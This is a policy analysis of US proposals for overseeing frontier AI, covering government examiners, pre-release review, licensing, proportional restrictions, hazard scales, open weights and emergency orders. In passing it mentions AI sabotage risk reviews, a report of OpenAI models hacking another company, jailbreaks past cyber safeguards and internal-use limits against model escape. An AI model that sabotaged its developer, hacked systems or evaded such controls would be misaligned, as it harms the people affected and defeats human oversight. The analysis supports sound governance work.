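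The proposal draws on federal supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and on the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. It also calls for a common scale of AI hazards, like the one the Energy Department uses for nuclear facilities, with specific safeguards for each level of danger. This would help the examiners a good deal, because without written rules they could offer only opinions, and the company has more people to argue with them. The proposal does not settle which agency would employ the examiners or how many there would be.

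The draft SAFE AI Act, a House bill from two Democrats and a Republican, takes the same approach. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or public release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills on frontier AI, but note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A developer may release several generations of models in that time.

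AI companies have given private reviewers some of this access by invitation. In 2025 the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work. METR saw material that Anthropic had left out of the public version, then published its own review, which agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. Such reviews can be useful, but a company can choose not to invite a reviewer again.

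Resident examiners may come to see things as the company does. They eat in its canteen, depend on its staff for explanations, and may hope to work there one day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, moves them to a different plant after seven years at most. Examiners can also miss problems despite being on site. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from its London office, although the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that the examiners had failed to follow up warning signs.

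ARI suggests a way to reduce both problems, using an imaginary developer called Unicorn as an example. Resident examiners follow the company's work for months. Unicorn gives formal notice 45 days before it plans to use a new model internally, and a separate team comes from a national laboratory to test the finished model. The resident examiners can tell this team where to look. Each visiting specialist covers one type of danger across all the developers, so the specialists can compare Unicorn's model with its rivals' and don't work with Unicorn's staff every day.

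This arrangement needs the most people. If six companies each had ten residents and the laboratory had 40 specialists, the government would need 100 experts whom those companies would also like to hire. In ARI's scenario, the laboratory has special freedom over hiring and pay, which it would probably need. Employing the experts would cost little compared with what the companies spend, and a fee on developers could cover it without letting any of them choose an examiner.

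### How far a review binds the decision maker

In 1956 the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed plans for Fermi 1, an experimental nuclear reactor near Detroit. The committee told the Atomic Energy Commission that it did not have enough information to be confident that the reactor could run safely on that site. The commission approved construction anyway and at first kept the committee's report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee by statute and requiring the commission to send it every application for a power reactor and publish its reports. The commission could still reject the committee's advice.

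Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Nobody was hurt, and the accident doesn't prove that the committee would have prevented it. But the committee's request for more information looks reasonable in hindsight, and a published report at least lets people judge the decision later.

None of the AI proposals gives a technical reviewer the final say. This is reasonable, because testers can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker but have no special authority to decide how much danger is worth accepting for its benefits. CAISI and the UK institute only advise, as does the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the regulator to a dangerous model. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models and the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to block a release.

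Anthropic's framework includes an optional rule that officials may not act on their own assessment of risk. Under that rule, a private evaluator couldn't order a restriction, but it could often prevent one by finding no risk that would justify it. Credit rating agencies had similar influence because US regulators had written ratings into the rules on what banks and funds could own. A reviewer with that much influence should not depend on the company it reviews for its income. The rule therefore makes sense only if evaluators are also assigned at random and paid from pooled funds, both of which the framework also leaves optional.

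An IVO under the FRONTIER Act can warn the Secretary through a referral, but the Secretary doesn't have to act on it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before deciding on an emergency order but can overrule that official. The July bill's referral clause doesn't require the Secretary to give reasons for declining to issue an order. The 1957 rule would fit here with little change. The law could require the Secretary to explain publicly why an IVO's referral was turned down, leaving out any details useful to an attacker.

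## Review before release and the power to refuse it

Test results are most useful before a model is released, when nobody depends on it yet and nobody outside the company has a copy. The American plans for review before release range from a voluntary examination of the model to a power to block its release. They differ most in what happens when the government doesn't respond, responds late or objects.

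| Plan | If the government is silent or late | If the government objects |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer may release | The developer may release, but officials keep their other powers, such as export controls |
| Joint Commitment | The developer has no government answer to wait for | No agreed consequence |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer may release once a deadline passes | The developer may release, but must publish the findings and its response |
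| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Unclear | The developer may release if it has taken part in the testing |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer may release | An agency can seek fines, a ban on the developer's next models or, in extreme cases, limits on the current one |

### Voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. An earlier draft, which the White House scrapped in May, had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cyber-defence agency 60 days to design a voluntary scheme:

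1. The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the scheme. The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer.

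The order has no procedure for when a review overruns or a developer disagrees with the result. It also states that the scheme does not authorise a mandatory licence. Under the scheme alone, a developer can therefore ignore an objection and release its model. But another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Lutnick used one of those powers to take Anthropic's models offline.

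Later that month, at the administration's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. The voluntary scheme wasn't due until 1 August, so officials were asking for something like its third step before they had finished designing the scheme. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that argued with officials about a model already on sale.

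Conner calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system, and a developer planning a major release does now have good reason to get the government's agreement first. In other ways, the arrangement is worse for the developer than a licence would be. Someone who applies for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, gets reasons for a refusal and can appeal. A company that receives an informal request has none of these protections, and the administration has kept even the finished framework private. The public record doesn't show how much OpenAI acted from fear of an export-control letter and how much from its own caution.

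A company that takes part may face restrictions as well as a month's delay. Fortune (2026), relaying a report by Axios, described plans to hold submitted models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit use by the developer's own staff. Limiting staff use would seriously burden a company whose engineers use each new model to write code. It would also address a gap, because the other plans for review before release mostly leave a developer free to use the model internally during the review.

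### The companies' joint commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump published the voluntary safety pact that six companies had signed at the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

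The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). They also promised to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside auditors would assess these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on them.

The government has no role in release decisions under the pact. If an auditor and a company disagree about whether a model is ready, the company's own directors presumably decide. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The pact relies on outside audits, but according to Duball, Trump told reporters that outsiders find it very hard to get into such complex models.

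Giving internal safety teams more authority is still worthwhile. On the day of the meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security for months before its models hacked another company. A safety team with the power to stop a test might have helped. But the executives who promise to listen to such a team can also overrule it, and they face no penalty for breaking their promise.

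In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute commentary, Londono (2026) welcomes the pact as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, by contrast, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the danger. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the pact as a start. The pact is a very weak substitute for review before release, because it does not require anyone outside the company to see the model before customers do.

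### Compulsory review without a veto

OpenAI's June blueprint would make the government's review compulsory but leave the release decision with the developer. CAISI would test the most capable models before public release, assess their abilities, the strength of their safeguards and the remaining risk, and then recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

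If CAISI missed its statutory deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint does not propose a length for that deadline.

The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this rule's default should be reversed, because the review is weakest when CAISI is busiest. In a hypothetical year when CAISI could finish 12 evaluations and developers submitted 20 models, eight would be released without a completed review. CAISI would presumably test the most worrying models first, which would limit the damage, but developers could learn to submit when the queue was long.

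OpenAI's rule does protect against an agency keeping a product off the market by doing nothing. If silence meant refusal, an agency that failed to respond, whether deliberately or for lack of funding, would block the product without ever having to defend a decision.

American merger law has a workable compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials say nothing, the merger can go ahead. To extend the wait, they have to ask for more information, and to stop the merger after that they generally have to go to court. An AI law could likewise let a developer release its model after 30 days unless CAISI gave written reasons for a single extension of fixed length. The institute also suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission.

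The right default also depends on whether the government can correct a mistake. The government's silence can reasonably count as approval for a hosted model, but if the developer wants to publish the model's weights, it makes more sense to treat silence as a refusal, at least for a limited period.

If CAISI objects on time, OpenAI's plan relies on embarrassment and lawsuits. A published warning could put off customers, and people harmed by the model could cite it in court. The blueprint opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harms, but it doesn't say what standard of care a court should apply. These pressures may be enough for ordinary faults, but as the institute points out, a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. If CAISI publicly warns that a model gives dangerous help and the model stays on sale, attackers also learn which product to try. CAISI would have to keep details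 that could help them out of its warning.

The compulsory review would also start only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint doesn't name anyone to decide when that is. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks. If Congress let the override take effect before the review began, developers could spend years under neither the state rules nor the federal review. Congress could easily avoid this by having the override take effect on the first day of compulsory testing.

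#### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would assign the testing to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and already handle classified work. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and weights. Anyone who released such a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

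The bill would ban a developer from releasing a model only if the developer did not take part in the tests, though people often describe it as a licensing bill. It sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully and got an alarming result could still release its model. The bill treats the testing partly as preparation for a stricter system. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, and the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

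Delay is a harder case because the bill gives the department no deadline for finishing a test. A developer that had handed over everything and was still waiting could argue that it was taking part in the testing and so was free to release its model. With a penalty of $1 million a day at stake, its lawyers would probably want the department to confirm that in writing. This would give officials an informal veto that the bill doesn't grant.

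### A power to block

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further than OpenAI. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models with aeroplanes and proposes a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. Outside testers would examine models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that posed unacceptable risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research.

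Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published alongside the essay, turns this into a set of options for legislators. An agency would review the developer's system cards and risk reports and the independent evaluator's work, looking for any of four violations:

1. The developer or evaluator has not completed and published the required documents.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
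3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards on.

The agency could then pursue fines, bar the developer from deploying more covered models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, require limits on models already in use.

Anthropic's framework lets a developer deploy a model without a certificate. The developer publishes a system card when it deploys the model, and the agency acts if it finds a violation. This is a weaker check than the comparison with aeroplanes suggests, because an airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design.

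Suppose a company releases a model in March, and in June its evaluator finds that the model's filters don't stop it from helping with biological weapons. The agency can fine the company and delay its next model, and it can restrict the March model if it considers the case extreme. But if the company published the weights in March, restricting the model achieves very little. An evaluator might catch the danger sooner if the company was already using the model internally, because the six-monthly risk reports cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale. But the company doesn't have to wait for the evaluator's opinion before releasing the model. If Congress wants to create the power to block releases that Amodei describes, it should require the evaluator to finish its review before release, at least for open-weight models.

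The developer can keep selling if the agency is slow, but if the evaluator is slow, the developer lacks the required review. That is the first violation on the list, and it puts the developer's next model at risk. A developer would therefore have a reason to choose an evaluator for speed as well as leniency.

If the agency and the evaluator disagree, the outcome depends on whether Congress adopts the framework's optional rule that the agency may not act on its own view of the risk. Under that rule, officials could challenge a reassuring review only over the evaluator's qualifications, independence, time or access. An agency convinced that a model was dangerous would be tempted to claim that a competent evaluator had too little time. The rule would also do little to limit the government if Congress followed another of Anthropic's suggestions and made a government body the evaluator, because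 that body's finding of danger would count as a violation. A further option would require the agency to go to court for any remedy.

A power to block models also has support in the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted this power and a legal duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would also override state laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September. A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own AI legislation. Democrats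 take control of both houses in January 2027, but the president can veto federal legislation, and Duball described Trump in September as still opposed to it.

### A wait before one model helps build the next

These plans all focus on models that outsiders will use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) gives a preliminary outline of legislation that would apply earlier. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

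The worry behind the speed limit is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one and the pace keeps rising. A fixed wait caps the number of rounds. If training takes 60 days, a developer could get through about six generations in a year with no wait, and two or three with a 90-day wait. If AI cut the training time to 10 days, the developer could get through 36 generations in a year with no wait, but still fewer than four with a 90-day wait. This design is sensible because the rule would slow developers relatively little now and much more if development sped up.

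An automatic wait also avoids some of the problems of silence and disagreement, because nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous before the wait begins. But it delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones. Someone must also decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last. A developer that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the rule, unless the law compared each model with the one in use a year earlier. And outsiders can't easily see how a company uses a model internally, so the rule would probably depend on the resident evaluators that Amodei also wants.

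Blocking a training run is harder to justify on evidence than blocking a release, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Officials would have to rely on the size of the planned run, the developer's security and tests of the previous model. A rule that set conditions on these factors in advance would be much easier to apply fairly than a general power to stop runs that looked risky.

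Anthropic has begun to apply a milder version to itself. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. With 60-day training runs, a 14-day wait would still allow almost five generations a year. The company gave something up by delaying, which makes the proposal more credible than a statement alone would. But if every company waits equally long, the leader keeps its lead, and Anthropic is at or near the front. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

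### Objections to licensing

Opponents of a government veto object that it would delay useful products. If a model stays competitive for six months, a 30-day review takes a sixth of that time and a 90-day review takes half. Hospitals, researchers and security teams would also have to wait for the model, while foreign developers outside the American system could release theirs without waiting.

A short review can overlap with the testing that companies already do before a launch, so 30 days of government access may delay a release by less than 30 days. A 90-day review would be much harder to fit into that testing. A better way to limit delays is to keep the review narrow, as Amodei proposes with his four areas of risk, and to allow small updates without another review.

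Reviews also tend to grow, as Amodei himself argues about medicine. In the same June essay where he calls for an FAA for AI, he complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators, partly because they assume that most candidates don't work and that many are unsafe. He grants that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic trade-offs. He thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify the risk of over-regulation, but that most of the products it will help create are not. His position is coherent, but an AI regulator could easily pick up the same habits as a drug regulator, since it too would get more blame for a disaster it allowed than for benefits it delayed.

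Approval also does not guarantee safety. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would depend on developers at least as heavily, because they employ most of the experts. But the case also supports giving regulators the power to reverse an approval, since the FAA was able to ground the aircraft and keep it out of American service for about 20 months while Boeing fixed the faults.

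Another objection is that licensing protects the largest companies. If a review costs $5 million in staff time and computing, that is 0.05% of the annual budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 5% for one that spends $100 million. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the smaller company, but it would have to pay the full cost as soon as it grew past them. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. Government-funded testing would reduce the cost to companies.

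The voluntary system may be harder on small companies than a law would be, because they can plan for a published rule. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* complains that only a handful of large developers will learn the standards for advanced models. Fortune found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit their models. Some argued that being left out could push customers towards closed models that seemed to have government approval.

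The most serious objection is that an official who can refuse a release could use that power as political leverage. The official could ask for a better price on a government contract, a change in how the model answers political questions, or silence about a policy. If the company gives way without a formal refusal, courts and journalists have nothing to examine. Londono had earlier complained for Cato that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, and that complaint is stronger if the government also controls their releases. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon is a reason to take this danger seriously.

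Supporters can answer that the government already had this leverage over Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 without any licensing law. A statute could replace that discretion with fixed grounds, a deadline and a duty to treat similar models alike. Amodei says any power to block must come with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

That answer works only if the new power replaces the old ones. Executive Order 14409 disclaims licensing but preserves every other power the agencies have. If a licensing law contained a similar clause, an official who lost under the new procedure could still send an export-control letter. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the statute the only route for stopping a model on safety grounds, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they intend for emergency orders.

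## Matching the restriction to the danger

Most dangers call for something milder than taking a model off the market. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) points out that two leading models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. Developers and officials have many options short of such a shutdown.

### The available measures

| Measure | Danger it suits | Cost to users | Can officials undo it? |
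|---|---|---|---|
| Required fix, such as a better filter | A known gap in the safeguards | More refusals of harmless requests | Yes |
| Closer monitoring | Misuse that shows up over many requests | Less privacy | Yes, but nobody can unread a conversation |
| Rate limits | Automated attacks, or copying by rivals | Heavy users wait or go elsewhere | Yes, at once |
| Removing one function | Danger from one ability, such as running code | Products that need the function stop working | Yes |
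| Vetted customers only | Abilities that professionals need and criminals want | Small firms and anonymous users lose access | Yes |
| Delayed release | Unfinished tests, or defenders who need time to prepare | Everyone waits | Lost time doesn't come back |
| Suspension | Serious danger that narrower measures can't control | Work stops, perhaps without warning | Yes, though some customers won't return |
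| Permanent withdrawal | Danger that no known safeguard can control | Customers rebuild around another model | Only if the developer keeps the weights |
| Limits on internal use | Escape, sabotage or theft inside the company | The company's own research slows down | Yes |
| Limits on training | Abilities that nobody could safely contain | A later or weaker model | A paused run can restart from a saved copy |

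Limits on internal use and training are harsher than a suspension, but they also address dangers that a suspension does not. For example, if a model might sabotage its developer's systems, withdrawing it from the public does nothing to prevent that.

Even a mild measure has to fit the threat. Suppose an attacker must send 50,000 requests to search a large program for flaws. A limit of 1,000 requests a day per account would make the search take 50 days, but an attacker with 50 accounts could finish in one day. The limit therefore works only if the developer can detect linked accounts. It would not stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer about biology.

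Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for wider vetting through "Know Your Customer" checks, like those banks must run on their clients. Large companies would pass these checks easily, which suits Microsoft because it sells to them, but a freelance security researcher might not.

The harm a suspension causes depends heavily on whether customers can switch to another system. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that businesses could need a second system ready to take over if the government turns off the first.

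### The proportionality test

Lawyers have a standard way to judge whether a measure goes too far. German courts developed it, and courts in Canada, Britain and the European Union use versions of it. A measure must meet four conditions:

1. It serves a legitimate aim.
2. It is suited to that aim, meaning that it would help to achieve it.
3. It is no more restrictive than needed.
4. It does not cost more than it protects.

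In 2009 the British government barred financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court accepted that the order's aim was legitimate but struck it down, partly because the government had singled out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks also posed. An order against one AI company for a flaw that its competitors share would be open to the same objection.

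Under the third condition, a milder measure rules out a harsher one only if it would work about as well. If the milder measure would leave noticeably more danger, the harsher one passes this condition. It must then meet the fourth, which requires the extra protection to be worth the extra burden.

American courts don't apply this test to regulation in general, although they ask similar questions when the government restricts speech. Officials could still use the test to choose a measure.

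### A worked case: a flaw in cyber safeguards

Suppose a developer hosts a model that programmers use to write and run code. An outside tester finds a way to word requests so that they get past the model's cyber safeguards. The model then writes working attacks on unrepaired flaws in hospital software, but only when it can run its own code to test each attempt. No other public model can do this. The developer needs 30 days to build a better filter. Officials estimate a 10% chance that an attack costing just over $1 billion will happen in that time, so the expected loss is about $100 million. All the figures are invented.

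*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how broadly they work and how easily people can use them. The proposal resembles the system that security teams use to score software flaws. The hospital flaw would score high for the ability it unlocks. The Fable 5 jailbreak would score low if Anthropic is right that other public models could write the same code. A shared scale would at least have shown which part of the grade the company and the government disagreed about.

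**Legitimate aim.** Preventing attacks on hospitals is a legitimate aim, so any measure that officials choose for that reason passes this test. Also requiring the developer to accept a lower price on a government contract would fail it.

**Suitability.** Limits on internal use fail because the danger comes from customers. A limit of 500 requests a day fails as well, because in this case an attack takes only about 40. Requiring the better filter passes, but for the next 30 days it protects nobody. Officials need something to cover the gap:

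| Measure | Expected loss prevented in 30 days | Cost to users in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | $30 million | $2 million |
| Only vetted customers can run code | $80 million | $10 million |
| Only vetted customers can use the model | $80 million | $90 million |
| Suspension | $95 million | $150 million |
| Permanent withdrawal | $95 million | $150 million, with more to follow |

Vetting every customer fails the necessity test because vetting only those who run code prevents just as much loss for a ninth of the cost. Permanent withdrawal also fails, because a suspension would protect people equally well until the filter is ready. The suspension passes because no milder measure prevents quite as much loss.

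**Balance.** The suspension fails this test because it costs $150 million to prevent a loss of $95 million. Part of that cost arises because hospital security staff can no longer use the model to find and repair the same flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI sells such models, but it is right that the same abilities serve both sides.

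Monitoring passes all four steps of the test, and so does restricting code to vetted customers. The test rules out excessive measures but doesn't rank the others, so officials could lawfully choose monitoring alone. Vetting would be better, because it prevents $50 million more in losses and costs $8 million more. Officials should order the new filter at the same time, and lift the restriction once the filter works.

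The answer also depends on what officials compare a suspension with, and a reviewer should compare each measure with the next mildest one. If the chance of an attack were 20%, vetting for code would prevent $160 million in losses for $10 million, and a suspension would prevent $190 million for $150 million. The suspension would look worthwhile compared with doing nothing, but compared with vetting it would prevent only another $30 million in losses for another $140 million. It would be worth that extra $140 million if the feared attack would cost $10 billion and its chance were 10%, because it would then prevent $150 million more in losses than vetting.

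### Partial orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict all or part of a model's development, release or internal use. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives says an order may apply to:

- particular people or categories of people;
- particular purposes or uses;
- particular means or channels of access;
- use with or without specified safeguards.

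In the hospital case, the Secretary could stop unvetted customers from running code and restrict nothing else. The Secretary could also forbid running code unless a named filter is switched on. That order would be particularly good because the restriction would end as soon as the developer switched on the filter.

If the developer could remove the danger through corrective action, the order must describe that action. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issues an order, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it.

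A partial restriction stays partial only if the developer can separate the people or uses it covers from the rest. June's export-control letter barred only foreign users on its face, but Anthropic couldn't tell who was foreign and had to shut out everyone. The bill doesn't require officials to check whether a developer can make the separation. They could find out with one call to the company's engineers, so the law may as well require it.

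The bill does not require the Secretary to start with the narrowest order that would work. It partly makes up for this by requiring the Secretary to rescind any part of an order that could end without creating an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer can apply for this. In effect, this is a necessity test applied after the restriction has begun.

But the bill has no equivalent of the balancing step. In the hospital case, vetting for code would leave a 2% chance of a billion-dollar attack. If the Secretary considered that chance material, the bill would allow a full suspension however much it harmed hospitals and programmers. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to explain why a narrower order would not be enough and what harm the chosen order would do.

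### Hazard levels

Officials who choose measures case by case may treat similar models differently. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, unsigned and dated November 2026, proposes a scale of AI hazard levels with required safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The federal standards institute and the Energy Department's laboratories would write it with defence, intelligence and health agencies. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

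The proposal names two precedents. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread if the safeguards failed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels for laboratories. Scientists at the lowest level work at an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, while those at the highest wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets to handle viruses such as Ebola.

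A danger scale for AI models might require monitoring at level 2, customer vetting at level 3 and a ban on publishing weights at level 4. Testers would set a model's level by examining it with its safeguards off, then check whether the safeguards required at that level work. Developers could read the rules before spending money on a launch, and competitors could see whether officials had applied them evenly.

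Companies already set their own thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model would need extra protection, and all twelve company policies that METR compared use thresholds of some kind. But a company can move its threshold when a profitable model crosses it. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, also includes principles for grading AI risks.

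The comparison with germs has limits because a virus in a freezer stays much the same, while a model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools. Biosafety rules partly address this by considering the work as well as the germ. A laboratory can test blood samples containing HIV at level 2, but growing the virus in large volumes calls for level 3. Similarly, a model that only answers questions could have a lower level than the same model running code by itself.

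Fixed levels also don't reflect whether substitutes exist. If ten equally capable models are freely available, vetting the customers of an eleventh achieves little. An annual review of the scale could address this and move models up as well as down.

### Open weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so the main dispute is whether publication should face a stricter test than hosted release.

One reason for a stricter test is that a model's abilities can grow after release. MIRI (2024), a research institute focused on the dangers of advanced AI, told the US government that this growth can raise an apparently harmless model above an acceptable level of risk. Evaluations at release may therefore understate what people will eventually do with the model.

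Safeguards on models with published weights are also easy to remove. *Public safety*, part of a 2024 study by the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, notes that removing them takes far less skill and money than training a new model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, though it doesn't prove that the instructions would work.

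A government review of an open model should test the version that attackers would use. This would address the objection that such reviews are pointless because attackers will use a different version from the one tested. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that the result stayed below the company's "High" level. A law could require an independent evaluator to run the same kind of test.

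A calculation shows how much stricter the test might be for a published model than for a hosted one. Suppose users may discover a dangerous ability soon after release. A developer that hosts the model can fix the problem within a month, while published copies stay useful to attackers for 36 months. If officials would accept a 5% chance of such a discovery for the hosted model, they should accept only about 0.14% for the published one to keep the expected time at risk the same. But if someone else publishes an equally capable model after four months, the first release adds only four months of danger, and the acceptable chance rises to 1.25%.

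Foreign competition matters here because a strict American rule could leave users with equally capable Chinese weights and fewer American ones. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible release, but it also notes that American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models and that Chinese developers increasingly publish theirs. Nearly 200 US start-ups have warned that a broad ban on Chinese models could raise prices and reduce competition, TechRepublic reports.

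Opponents of a stricter test also value what outsiders do with the weights. NTIA's *Policy approaches* warns that restrictions could slow research, including safety research, and push investment to more permissive countries. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe?* adds that open models give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they might otherwise lack. The economic benefit is harder to measure, and Özcan and colleagues found few studies of it. Demand is clear, though. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

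In 2024 NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and act when the risks were large enough. It suggested tracking the gap in ability between open and closed models, which the calculation above also requires. The weakness is that evidence from one published model can only help officials decide about the next.

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course, in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe. A developer might host the model for six months, give outside researchers the weights under secure conditions, and then publish them if nobody finds a serious danger. This seems right for models near the top of a hazard scale. For weaker models, or ones no more capable than those already available, the delay would do more harm than it prevented.

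The American bills handle the publication of weights less carefully. The AI Kill Switch Act would make covered companies keep technical control of their deployed models, according to TechRepublic. No company can keep control of a model once its weights are published, so the duty could amount to a ban on open release, however weak the model. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says such a change requires a new report. The report can come out at the same time as the weights, so thousands of people could download them before an official reads about the danger. Requiring the report 60 days before release would give officials time to use their powers before the weights are out.

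## Emergency orders against models already in use

When officials learn that a model already in use is dangerous, they may need to act before anyone can hold a hearing. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give them two kinds of order. They could issue a provisional order quickly, on thin evidence, for at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, though the Secretary of Commerce could renew it. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a simpler power with fewer limits.

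### The calendar in section 8

The dates below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' July text. Day 0 is the day the developer receives the order, which takes effect at once.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The Secretary warns the developer and lets it respond and fix the fault, unless the danger is too imminent |
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
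| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the request arrived on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, and the bill sets no minimum length for the warning before the order. A source at Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes' warning in June, and a future Secretary could argue that that is enough. A Secretary who gives no warning must explain in writing why the danger left no time for one, serve that explanation with the order, and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the fault.

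The Secretary must hold a hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving a hearing request. The Secretary may appoint a hearing officer to run it. So either the Secretary, who issued the order, or someone the Secretary chose judges whether the evidence is adequate.

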